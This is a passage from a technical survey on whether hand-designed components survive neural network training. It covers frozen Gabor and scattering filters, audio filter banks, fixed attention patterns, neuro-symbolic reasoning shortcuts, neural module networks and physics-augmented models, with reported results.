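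The timing argument is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it. They too added the calculator after pretraining, and each training example used it exactly once, at the end of the user's message. An external program could have done the same job at that point. They leave pretraining with the module and complex word problems to future work.

Weng and colleagues argue for compiled networks over external tools, which require a language model that can write code or call functions. Their compiled networks worked with models from 60 million to 175 billion weights and slowed them by only 1 to 3%. This argument was stronger when few small models could use tools. They also say that gradients can pass through their modules but not through an external program, which should make it easier for a model to adapt to new tasks. However, their rule for choosing between the model and the module takes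 the highest score, and that step has no useful gradient. The gated calculator also blocks gradients, which is why it needed labelled operands.

Neural Comprehension and the external program were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy on addition and subtraction problems. For a single sum typed into a chat, the external calculator is the better choice because the gated calculator still gets one or two answers in a hundred wrong. A built-in module would have a clearer advantage if a model needed to do many small calculations in a single pass without writing them down. That would also be a demanding test of whether the model learns to use the module during training, because no rule or label would indicate when to use it.

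## Fixed and hand-set detectors in vision, hearing and attention

An edge detector can still be useful when its weights are slightly off, unlike an adder, which gives wrong answers. A network can also do well with many different sets of detectors. This makes detectors easier to build in than arithmetic, but harder to interpret when training leaves one unchanged.

### The Gabor filter

Many hand-made detectors are variations on the *Gabor filter*, a wave inside a bell-shaped window. For images, one version is

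G(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · sin(ξu)

with u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The angle θ sets the orientation, so u is the distance across the edge and v the distance along it. The frequency ξ sets how fine the pattern is, σ sets the size of the window, and γ sets how quickly the window fades along the edge.

With θ = 0 and γ = 0, sampling the formula on a 3×3 grid gives the Prewitt filter, whose three rows are all −a, 0, a. If γ is about 1.18σ instead, the outer rows are half as strong as the middle one, which gives the Sobel operator.

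Replacing the sine with a cosine gives a filter for stripes. Designers often apply both filters and combine their responses a and b as √(a² + b²), which changes little when the pattern shifts slightly. The *Morlet wavelet* is such a pair, corrected so that its response to a flat patch is exactly zero. For sound, the formula uses time instead of space. The frequency ξ then sets the pitch the filter responds to, and a longer window narrows the band of pitches.

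Networks can learn similar filters even when nobody builds them in. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) notes that the first layers of convolutional networks resemble wavelets, and *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) cites work in which networks trained on raw sound tended to learn filters for bands of frequencies. Finding Gabor-like filters after training therefore does not show that the designer's filters survived, and a fixed Gabor bank probably provides filters similar to those that training would have produced anyway.

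### Freezing the first layers

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, replaced the early layers of image classifiers with a *scattering transform*, a fixed calculation built from Morlet wavelets:

1. Apply wavelets at several scales and orientations.
2. Keep only the size of each response, √(a² + b²).
3. Average the sizes over a neighbourhood, so that small shifts of the image make little difference.
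4. Apply the wavelets again to the sizes from step 2 and average those results too, which recovers some of the detail that step 3 loses.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, two scales and eight orientations make 16 wavelets, and the transform produces 81 values per colour channel at each position. Only the layers after it learn. The table compares these hybrids with networks trained from the pixels up:

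| Training images | Frozen scattering front end | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 76.0% | 70.1% |

The ImageNet comparison is with a network of similar size, ResNet-18. A much larger one, ResNet-200, reached 78.3%.

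The frozen filters helped most when training images were scarce, but this advantage depends on how else the designer compensates for the scarcity. *Parametric Scattering Networks* repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The frozen front end was still ahead with 100 images (43.2% against 38.8%), but slightly behind with 500 and three points behind with 1,000. On a set of 1,188 photographs of materials such as cloth and wood, it led by 68.8% to 51.2%. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) reports that a significant gap remained between hybrids and fully trained networks, despite several improvements to the hybrids.

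The later layers receive only the scattering output, so they cannot bypass the front end, though they can ignore individual wavelets. Oyallon and colleagues examined how the first trainable layer used the wavelets in a simpler ImageNet network. They rewrote the layer's weights as sums of waves over the wavelets' orientations. Setting the smallest 80% of the coefficients to zero, without retraining, lowered accuracy by only two points. Most of the remaining weight was on waves that vary slowly across orientations, so the layer averaged over neighbouring orientations and became less sensitive to small rotations. The researchers had chosen wavelets partly to handle rotation, so training in this network used the frozen filters roughly as intended.

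### A fixed model of the visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) introduces VOneNet, which begins with a frozen block that imitates V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex. The block has 512 channels of Gabor filters, whose orientations, frequencies and sizes follow measurements from real neurons. Half of the channels pass through a ReLU to imitate "simple cells", and the other half combine a sine and a cosine filter to imitate "complex cells". The block then adds random noise with variance equal to each channel's activation, which approximates the noise in real neurons. A trainable layer compresses the 512 channels and passes the result to an ordinary network.

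The researchers trained VOneNets on ImageNet and tested them on clean photographs, on photographs with common flaws such as blur and snow, and under attack. An attack here is a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that someone computes from the network's own gradients to cause a mistake. The scores for ResNet50 with and without the V1 block were:

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
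|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With V1 block | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With V1 block, no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| With V1 block, filter settings drawn uniformly | 71.2% | 51.5% | 38.9% |
| With V1 block, no simple cells | 69.6% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| With V1 block, no complex cells | 72.5% | 46.6% | 40.6% |
| Trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

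The frozen filters alone raised accuracy under attack by only about four points. Adding the V1 block's noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half the robustness gain of the full block. The combination seems to change what the later layers learn, because more than half of the gain under attack remained when the researchers switched the noise off after training.

Dapello and colleagues trained each variant from scratch, so these comparisons show what a part contributes to training, not how much a finished network depends on it. No variant unfreezes the Gabor filters, so the study does not show whether the block would survive training. It might not, because the V1 block lowers accuracy on clean images by four points, and ordinary training rewards only accuracy on clean images. Training could therefore lower the loss by changing the filters, and the loss has no term that would preserve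 robustness.

A smaller study, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), looked at which of the frozen filters the later layers relied on. It trained two versions of a noise-free VOneNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. One version drew its filter settings from the biological measurements, and the other uniformly from the same range. The biological version was 7.85% more accurate on corrupted images, in relative terms, than an ordinary network, and the uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one.

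Training gave similar filters similar weights in both versions (a correlation of 0.75 across groups of filters). A filter's influence also depends on more than its weight, so Barbulescu and colleagues multiplied the weight by the number of filters in the group and their average activation. By that measure, a group's influence in one version was only weakly related to its influence in the other (a correlation of 0.18). High-frequency filters of a kind that the biological bank lacked dominated the uniform one. Freezing kept every filter intact, but the designer's choice of which filters to include largely determined which ones had the most influence. This measure is a rough estimate of how much the network used each group, and deleting the groups one at a time would have tested that directly.

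Two further comparisons suggest that the benefits are not specific to Gabor filters. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that a version of the older network AlexNet that blurred its activations before downsampling them was about as robust to attack as an AlexNet with the V1 block. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that adding the block to an AlexNet trained on blurred images made no significant difference to its performance. A frozen component may therefore duplicate a benefit that the training data or a simpler change already provides.

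### Eight filters for a whole network

Scattering and VOneNet freeze only the start of a network. Under the "master key filters" hypothesis, a handful of fixed spatial filters is enough for all the layers of a *depthwise-separable* network, which splits each convolution into two steps, first sliding a small filter over each channel separately and then mixing the channels at each position. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) compares eight such filters with the idealised ones of scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how images change as they are blurred. If a formula can replace the eight filters, a person could specify all the spatial filtering in such a network by hand.

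This would fix less of the network than it seems to. With filters of size k×k and C channels, the two steps have

k²C + C²

weights, and only the first term belongs to the spatial filters. For 7×7 filters and 256 channels, that is 12,544 weights out of 78,080, so 84% of the layer would remain trainable. The mixing step can also blend the outputs of several fixed filters into new shapes. Good accuracy from such a network would show that training can work with imposed filters, but the trainable weights would still decide what the filters were for.

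### Fixed attention patterns

Attention can also work with hand-chosen patterns, at least in translation. *Self-attention* moves information between positions within one sentence, and *cross-attention* moves it from the source sentence to the translation. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaces learned self-attention with a bell curve over positions that doesn't depend on what the words are. For example, a head whose curve is centred on the previous word, with a standard deviation of one word, gives that word about 40% of its attention, the words on either side of it 24% each, and those two places away 5% each.

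Models with these fixed patterns rivalled models with learned self-attention. Cross-attention mattered more. A model with fixed self-attention and only one cross-attention head translated slightly worse than an ordinary transformer. The choice of pattern also mattered, since spreading the encoder's attention evenly over the sentence reduced translation quality in preliminary tests.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) reports similar results for the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. Fixed patterns did not reduce overall translation quality, and they improved it when training data were scarce, much as frozen wavelets did for images. In a more specific test, however, heads that attended only to nearby positions seemed to make it harder to choose between the senses of an ambiguous word. This is plausible because the word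 that shows whether "bank" means a riverbank may be at the other end of the sentence. An average score for translation quality could easily hide this loss.

Networks with frozen detectors did clearly better than ordinary networks in some of these tests, including several with few training images and, with the help of added noise, those on attacked images. In other tests they did about as well or somewhat worse. These results give little evidence about whether training would have kept the detectors if they had not been frozen.

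### Wavelets that can move

*Parametric Scattering Networks* trained the scattering transform's filters, which are normally fixed. In the main version, training could change each wavelet's orientation, frequency, window size and aspect ratio, but the filters always remained Morlet wavelets. In another version, training could change every pixel of every filter. Each version started either from the standard design, which covers all scales and orientations evenly, or from wavelets with random settings.

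The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier has to work with the wavelets almost as they are, while a deep network can do much more with them:

| Wavelets | Linear, 100 images | Linear, 50,000 images | Deep network, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed, frozen | 36.0% | 65.6% | 92.3% |
| Designed, four settings free | 37.8% | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Designed, every pixel free | 32.3% | 64.5% | 93.0% |
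| Random, frozen | 29.8% | 57.7% | 85.4% |
| Random, four settings free | 34.8% | 69.4% | 93.4% |
| Random, every pixel free | 29.4% | 62.7% | 91.9% |

Letting training adjust the four settings improved on the standard design, so the design was good but not the best possible. With a linear classifier, letting training adjust every pixel made the designed filters worse than keeping them frozen. This is the closest case here to ordinary training from hand-set values, and it shows that training can damage a good detector, even one relevant to the task. The likely reason is overfitting, because there were only 100 images.

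To measure drift, the researchers paired each trained wavelet with the most similar one in the standard design and added up the differences in their settings. They plotted this distance during training for three datasets, with 1,188 images from each. The wavelets moved away from the standard design quickly on all three. On CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, they became more selective for orientation, which suits tasks where edges matter. On photographs of materials, they became less selective and moved the furthest.

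The wavelets moved further on the materials, but this did not improve accuracy there. A linear classifier scored 66.2% with frozen wavelets and 66.1% with trained ones. The larger movement may partly reflect the training set-up. For the classification tests on materials, the researchers trained the wavelet settings with a peak step size of 0.1, a hundred times that of the other weights. The peak was 0.06 for linear models on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the X-rays. The amount of drift therefore doesn't simply measure how badly the original design suited each dataset.

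Scattering is useful partly because its output changes little when an image is slightly rotated or stretched. On chest X-rays, the trained wavelets kept this stability, although their shapes had changed substantially. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) also replaces fixed wavelets with wavelets that have trainable settings, in this case for radar images.

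### Sound filters that hardly move

In speech recognition, the usual hand-made front end is a bank of filters spaced on the *mel scale*. To follow human hearing, the filters are narrow and close together at low pitches and wider at high pitches. LEAF replaces them with Gabor filters whose centre and width can change during training, and SincNet uses learnable filters of a different shape. Researchers usually start these learnable filters on the mel scale, and several have reported that the filters end up almost where they began.

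Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested whether the mel scale was already right by starting LEAF from four banks of 40 filters. Two followed human hearing (the mel scale and the similar Bark scale), one was evenly spaced, and one was deliberately poor, with random centres. They trained each version on two tasks, detecting when someone is speaking in noisy recordings and identifying 397 bird species from their calls.

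They measured drift with the *Jensen–Shannon distance* between a filter's frequency response before and after training. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For a filter that keeps its width, a distance of 0.07 corresponds to moving the centre by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and 0.51 to about 1.3 standard deviations. In the table, the speech score is F1, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector:

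| Starting filters | Speech: average drift | Speech: F1, frozen → trained | Birds: average drift | Birds: accuracy, frozen → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

On speech, the random filters changed the most during training but still performed clearly the worst. Training did not turn them into filters as good as those in the other three banks. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the optimisation is at fault, because all four banks would perform about equally well if it worked properly.

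The result for birds is less clear-cut, because the random filters moved towards even spacing and came within 0.3 percentage points of the mel filters. The evenly spaced filters, which performed best on both tasks, hardly moved on speech but moved a good deal on birds. A filter bank that looks unchanged in a plot may still have changed in a way that matters. On speech, training moved the mel filters by only 0.13 but raised their F1 score from 0.826 to 0.858, and the frozen and trained versions differed only in their filters.

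Trained filters do not always outperform fixed ones. On the speech task, a conventional front end with fixed mel filters had an F1 score of 0.847, slightly below the best trained bank, but a higher area under the ROC curve (0.881 against 0.858). *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) tested LEAF on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. LEAF only matched fixed mel filters when it learned from the labels, but beat them by 14 percentage points when it learned without labels. In the tests with labels, random starts were not as good as the mel scale, but they worked remarkably well. Whether unfreezing a detector helps therefore depends on the training signal as well as the detector.

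### Why a filter may stay where it is

A filter that hardly moves during training may already be close to the best setting for the task. It may also be at a poor setting but receive too little gradient, or have too small a step size, to leave it. Or the choice of filter may barely affect the loss, because the later layers can compensate for almost any reasonable filter bank. Measuring how far the filter moved cannot distinguish between these explanations, since all three predict little movement.

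The most useful test so far is to start training with deliberately bad filters, and the results differed between images and sound. On CIFAR-10, randomly initialized wavelets caught up almost completely with the designed ones when training could adjust their four settings and had all 50,000 images. The gradient was evidently strong enough to move bad filters, so weak gradients are unlikely to explain why the designed filters stayed comparatively close to where they started. On the speech task, the random filters did not catch up, which supports the view that training could not easily move them.

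The scattering results also support the idea that different filter banks can work equally well. The randomly initialized wavelets moved closer to the standard design during training but ended further from it than the wavelets that started there, yet the two banks differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. In such cases, a designer's filters may survive because they work well enough that there is little pressure to change them, even though quite different filters would have worked as well.

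For sound, a small step size seems an incomplete explanation. In LEAF, a filter's centre is a number between 0 and 1, and Anderson and colleagues trained with Adam at an initial step size of 0.001. Because Adam rescales each gradient, even a weak gradient that kept the same sign could move the centre by a tenth of its range in about 100 steps. More likely, the gradients kept changing direction, or the filters had settled into a local optimum, where any small change makes the loss worse. Anderson and colleagues suspect local optima but did not report the gradients.

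It would help to train the same filters at several step sizes while keeping the step size for the rest of the network unchanged. It would also help to shift some filters in a trained bank and train again. If the filters returned, this would show that the task favoured their old positions. If they stayed at the new positions with no loss of accuracy, the later layers must be able to use either set of positions.

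### Convolution as a starting point

A designer can also make a layer slide a filter over an image. A convolutional layer does this by construction, but a *fully connected* layer, in which every output has its own weight on every input, can do it only if someone sets its weights accordingly. For a grey image of 32×32 pixels and an edge map of the same size, such a layer has 1,048,576 weights. To write the Prewitt filter into it, the designer gives each output the filter's six nonzero weights in the right places and sets all its other weights to zero.

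Ordinary training does not enforce this arrangement. Each copy of the filter receives its own gradient, so the copies can drift apart. The zeros also receive gradients, so an output can come to depend on distant pixels. If the images always have a black border, the weights on border pixels get no gradient and keep their hand-set values while those in the middle change, so the filters stay intact only where there is nothing to detect.

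*Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) studies convolutional networks written into fully connected ones. According to *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), it found that gradient descent has difficulty reaching the regions of weight space that express convolutions. This is a good reason to set the initial weights there by hand. But as with compiled parity programs, we can't infer whether training will stay at a solution from how rarely it finds one.

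d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, built a version for transformers that makes departures easy to observe. They set the attention heads of an image transformer to behave like convolutions at first, so that each position attends to nearby ones. Each head also has a trainable gate g, which blends two patterns:

attention = g · (pattern based on position) + (1 − g) · (pattern based on content)

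While g is near 1, the head keeps its local pattern. If training lowers g, the head attends more to positions with relevant content, wherever they are. The researchers used this to study how attention becomes less local. The gate is a much more direct measure than the distance between weights, because it shows how much of the imposed pattern reaches the head's output. But it does not show whether later layers use that head. If training can also change the positional pattern, a high g does not prove that the pattern is still the original one.

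### Starting attention near a trained pattern

One can also initialise a network with an idealised version of what training usually produces, instead of designing a detector. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, noticed regularities in the weights of pretrained image transformers and used them to set the starting weights of new networks. The product of the query and key matrices starts close to the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices starts close to the negative identity matrix.

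When the first product is the identity, the attention score between two positions is the dot product of their vectors, so positions attend to others with similar content. The second product makes the layer subtract from the residual stream what it collects from those positions. These starting weights are set by hand, although the idea for them came from trained networks. Using them raised accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 4% on ImageNet. As with the DNA rules, the higher accuracy shows that the starting weights were useful, but not that their pattern survived training.

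*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024), a later study, provides some evidence that such a pattern can remain. It applies the approach to Mamba, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The researchers initialised some of Mamba's layers to approximate *linear attention*, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, then trained the network to copy strings. It learned to copy much faster than with the usual initialisation and generalised better to longer strings.

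After training, the pattern of influence between positions in one of these layers still had the structure of attention, and the researchers conclude that the layer continued to implement it. The pattern was sharper than that of plain linear attention, and the layer performed better on copying, a task well suited to attention. Training had apparently made the imposed computation more effective. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the method to MLPs, the other main kind of layer in a transformer.

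## Hybrid systems in which the module stays but its role changes

The frozen wavelets worked directly on images. In many hybrid systems, learned layers instead supply the fixed module's inputs or correct its outputs, so training can change the module's role without changing the module itself.

### Logical rules above learned perception

A *neuro-symbolic predictor* uses a neural network to turn an input into *concepts*, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and then applies hand-written rules to those concepts to produce an answer. Training data usually label only the answer, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels for them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

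The smallest example uses the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits and a fixed XOR rule combines them:

| True bits | Correct reading | XOR | Both bits flipped | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

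A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every answer right. The table covers all possible inputs, so collecting more labelled answers wouldn't help.

Marconato and colleagues used a task in which a network reads three bits from the input and a rule computes their XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Four of the eight possible readings produce each answer. If the network can map each of the eight inputs to any reading with the right answer, 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings fit the labels perfectly, and only one is the intended mapping. Another mapping gives 1, 0, 0 for every input with an odd number of ones and 0, 0, 0 for every other input. The network has then computed the XOR itself, and the rule only copies the first bit. Ablation would not reveal this, because deleting the rule would still break the system.

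The researchers trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on this three-bit XOR task until they had 30 nearly optimal runs of each. Every run had learned a shortcut, getting the XOR right while misreading some of the bits. When they made the network process each bit separately, none of the runs learned one. Separate processing alone still allows four mappings that give the right XOR, the correct one and three that flip two of the bits. If the same small network reads all three bits, however, it must flip all of them or none, and flipping all three changes the XOR. This probably explains why no run learned a shortcut. The remedy would fail with two bits, because flipping both leaves the XOR unchanged.

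*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. XOR, which is addition modulo 2, allows such shortcuts, and so does addition with other moduli. If a rule checks only the last digit of a sum, a network can read one digit as 1 too high and the other as 1 too low, wrapping around between 9 and 0, and still get every answer right.

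### Right answers from wrong concepts

Gaps in the training data make shortcuts easier. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, a network is given two handwritten digits and must output their sum. The training set contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12, for example, a network can mistake even digits for odd ones and still output the right sum.

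Marconato and colleagues tested three systems. DeepProbLog has a fixed logic layer, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks use the rules as a training penalty. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, first for the sums and then for the digits. All the systems already processed each digit separately:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
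| Plus some digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Plus entropy penalty | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Plus both | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Plus both and reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often, and reconstruction requires it to redraw the images from its concepts. Used alone, neither improved digit accuracy much, except that the entropy penalty raised it for Logic Tensor Networks while lowering accuracy on the sums. Combining them with digit labels worked well for two of the systems. Semantic Loss did worse, probably because it predicts the sum with a separate learned layer, which can compensate for misread digits.

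A second task can rule out shortcuts that one task allows. On another small set of digit pairs, the systems trained only on sums had a digit F1 of almost zero, and those trained only on products scored between 37.6 and 78.1. When the same systems had to give both the sum and the product, they scored between 98.3 and 99.8, because a misreading had to satisfy both rules.

The problem also appears in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. DeepProbLog used 21 concepts to decide whether a car could move forward, stop, or turn left or right. It scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts, and for some actions it gave the same set of concepts whatever was in the scene. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone reached only 60.3, so the combined system's concept score was about as good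 as could be expected. Concept labels did not help with left turns, because many examples wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent.

The logic layer guarantees that DeepProbLog's decisions follow the rules, but the rules apply to whatever the concept units have come to represent. Suppose a car learns under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its red-light unit can respond to pedestrians as well as red lights without causing any errors. If an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might ignore pedestrians too. In their survey of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use a version of this example and conclude that finding effective remedies without substantial labelling costs remains an open problem.

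In some cases, a few labelled examples may be enough to correct the concepts a hybrid system learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) modifies DeepProbLog to use prototypes, which are reference points for each concept in the network's internal representation. With one labelled example per concept, this raised the concept F1 from 4 to 96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, another artificial task. The method's theoretical argument assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters inside the network, which is easier to achieve for handwritten digits than for the wide range of things a driver might need to notice.

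### Modules called "find" and "count"

*Neural module networks* take a different approach. A program breaks a question into steps, and a named module carries out each step. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against an image, for example, the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]),
      count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

In these systems, the designer chooses the modules' names and connections, but training usually determines what they compute. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the trained modules do what their names suggest.

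For the image task, people marked the correct output of each module by drawing boxes around the right objects in 536 examples. For example, "find" should first select every dog, and "filter" should then keep only the black ones. The researchers counted a box as correct if the module gave it a probability above one half and it overlapped enough with a box that a person had drawn. They summarised the results as an F1 score from 0 to 1. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the system had to choose from boxes proposed by an object detector, which did not always match the human ones.

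The basic network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.11 for its modules. In one example, its "find" module assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet "count" returned the correct number. The "count" module was a flexible network with access to the image features, so it could do the work of "find" and "filter" itself.

Subramanian and colleagues tried replacing it with a hand-written module that adds up the probabilities. This module can return the right number only if the earlier modules pick out the right boxes. But it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A third version, with fewer than 300 trainable weights, learned to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes without using the image features.

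| Version of the network | Answers correct | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small trainable "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small "count", separated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small "count", pretrained "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small "count", both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The "separated words" versions hide from each module the words it is not supposed to use. Otherwise, the network's representation of "car" in "red car" can also encode that the car is red. "Find" can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. The researchers also pretrained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset with labelled objects. With both changes, the modules scored much higher, but still only about half the maximum.

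The researchers also tested networks that answer questions about a text. They scored the modules on how much probability they gave to the passages that people had marked, with a lower score meaning more probability. Supervising some of the modules' outputs improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. In a version trained without example programs, removing a module that could extract the answer directly improved the remaining modules' score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the F1 score for the answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

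### A pendulum with a learned correction

Scientists often know part of the equation that governs a system. They can keep the known part and train a network to supply the rest:

dx/dt = F_physics(x) + F_learned(x)

Consider a pendulum with friction. Its state x consists of its angle θ and angular velocity v, which change according to

dθ/dt = v
dv/dt = −ω₀² sin θ − αv

where ω₀ sets the frequency of small swings and α the strength of the friction. Suppose the designer knows the form of the gravity term but has left out friction. F_physics then has the components v and −ω² sin θ, where training estimates ω. The learned correction should supply the missing −αv. But for *any* value of ω, the data also fit perfectly if the correction to dv/dt is

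(ω² − ω₀²) sin θ − αv

If ω₀² is 1 and training settles on ω² = 0.25, the correction supplies three quarters of the gravity term as well as all the friction. If ω is close to zero, the correction supplies almost everything. The pendulum equation is still in the model and the forecasts are perfect, but the trained value of ω is not a usable estimate of ω₀.

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a method called APHYNITY, which looks for the smallest correction that still fits the data:

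minimise ‖F_learned‖, subject to F_physics + F_learned fitting every observed path

In practice, training minimises the size of the correction plus λ times the forecasting error, and raises λ as long as an error remains. If the set of possible physics models is closed and convex, exactly one of them is closest to the true dynamics, so the split between the physics model and the correction is unique.

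The researchers compared this with a correction of unrestricted size on simulated systems, where they knew the true parameters. The table gives the percentage error in the parameters recovered by training:

| System and physics supplied | Physics alone | Unrestricted correction | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no friction | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |
| Reaction–diffusion, diffusion only | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
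| Reaction–diffusion, complete | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Wave, no damping | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Wave, complete | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

(Reaction–diffusion equations describe substances that spread out and react with each other.)

When the known equation was incomplete, even an unrestricted correction improved the parameter estimates, because the equation no longer had to account for effects it did not describe. When the equations were already complete, however, an unrestricted correction made the parameter error ten times as large for the pendulum and about 150 times as large for reaction–diffusion. The trained correction therefore modeled some of the dynamics that the known equations could have described, though not all of them.

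The smallest correction isn't always the right one, however. Yin and colleagues work through a simplified pendulum and conclude that minimising the correction recovers the true frequency. This holds only if angle and velocity are uncorrelated in the data. For small swings, the smallest correction in fact gives

ω² = ω₀² + α · (average of θv) / (average of θ²)

For a lightly damped pendulum released from rest and followed until it has almost stopped, the second term is about −α². The experiments used a friction of α = 0.2. The paper gives the true period as 6 in one place and 12 in another, so this bias would put the frequency off by about 2% or 8%, respectively. Part of the remaining 4.0% error may therefore come from the criterion itself, and better training would not remove that part.

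### When the model ignores the physics

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, studied a harder case, in which the parameters differ from one example to the next. An encoder network compresses each recorded pendulum swing into a few numbers, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the swing. One of the numbers is meant to be ω, which enters a fixed pendulum equation. Learned networks can add terms to the equation and alter its solution. Takeishi and Kalousis warn that if these networks are flexible enough, the model may not use the equation at all.

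They use two kinds of penalty to prevent this. The first penalises the difference between the model's output and that of a physics-only version. When the correction is added to the equation and the noise is Gaussian, part of this penalty is the squared size of the correction, as in APHYNITY. For the second, they choose a value of ω, simulate a swing with the physics alone, and train the encoder to recover that value from the simulated swing.

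They ran the same comparison on a second system, in which heat or a substance spreads out and drifts along a line, and the parameter to recover is the diffusion coefficient:

| Model | Pendulum: reconstruction error | Pendulum: error in ω | Diffusion: reconstruction error | Diffusion: error in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
| Physics and networks, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
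| Physics and networks, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |

Without the penalties, the reconstructions were good but the parameter estimates were useless. The average error in the pendulum's ω was 1.04. The true values were spread evenly between 0.785 and 3.14, so always guessing the midpoint would have given an average error of 0.59. The average error in the diffusion coefficient was 0.258, larger than the entire range of true values, 0.01 to 0.1. For the pendulum, the comparison with the physics-only version mattered most, and without it the error in ω was still 0.889.

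### Concepts that carry extra information

In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network predicts concepts that a person chose, then bases its answer only on those predictions. Unlike most neuro-symbolic predictors, these models usually learn from labelled concepts. Even so, a unit that predicts one concept can also carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*.

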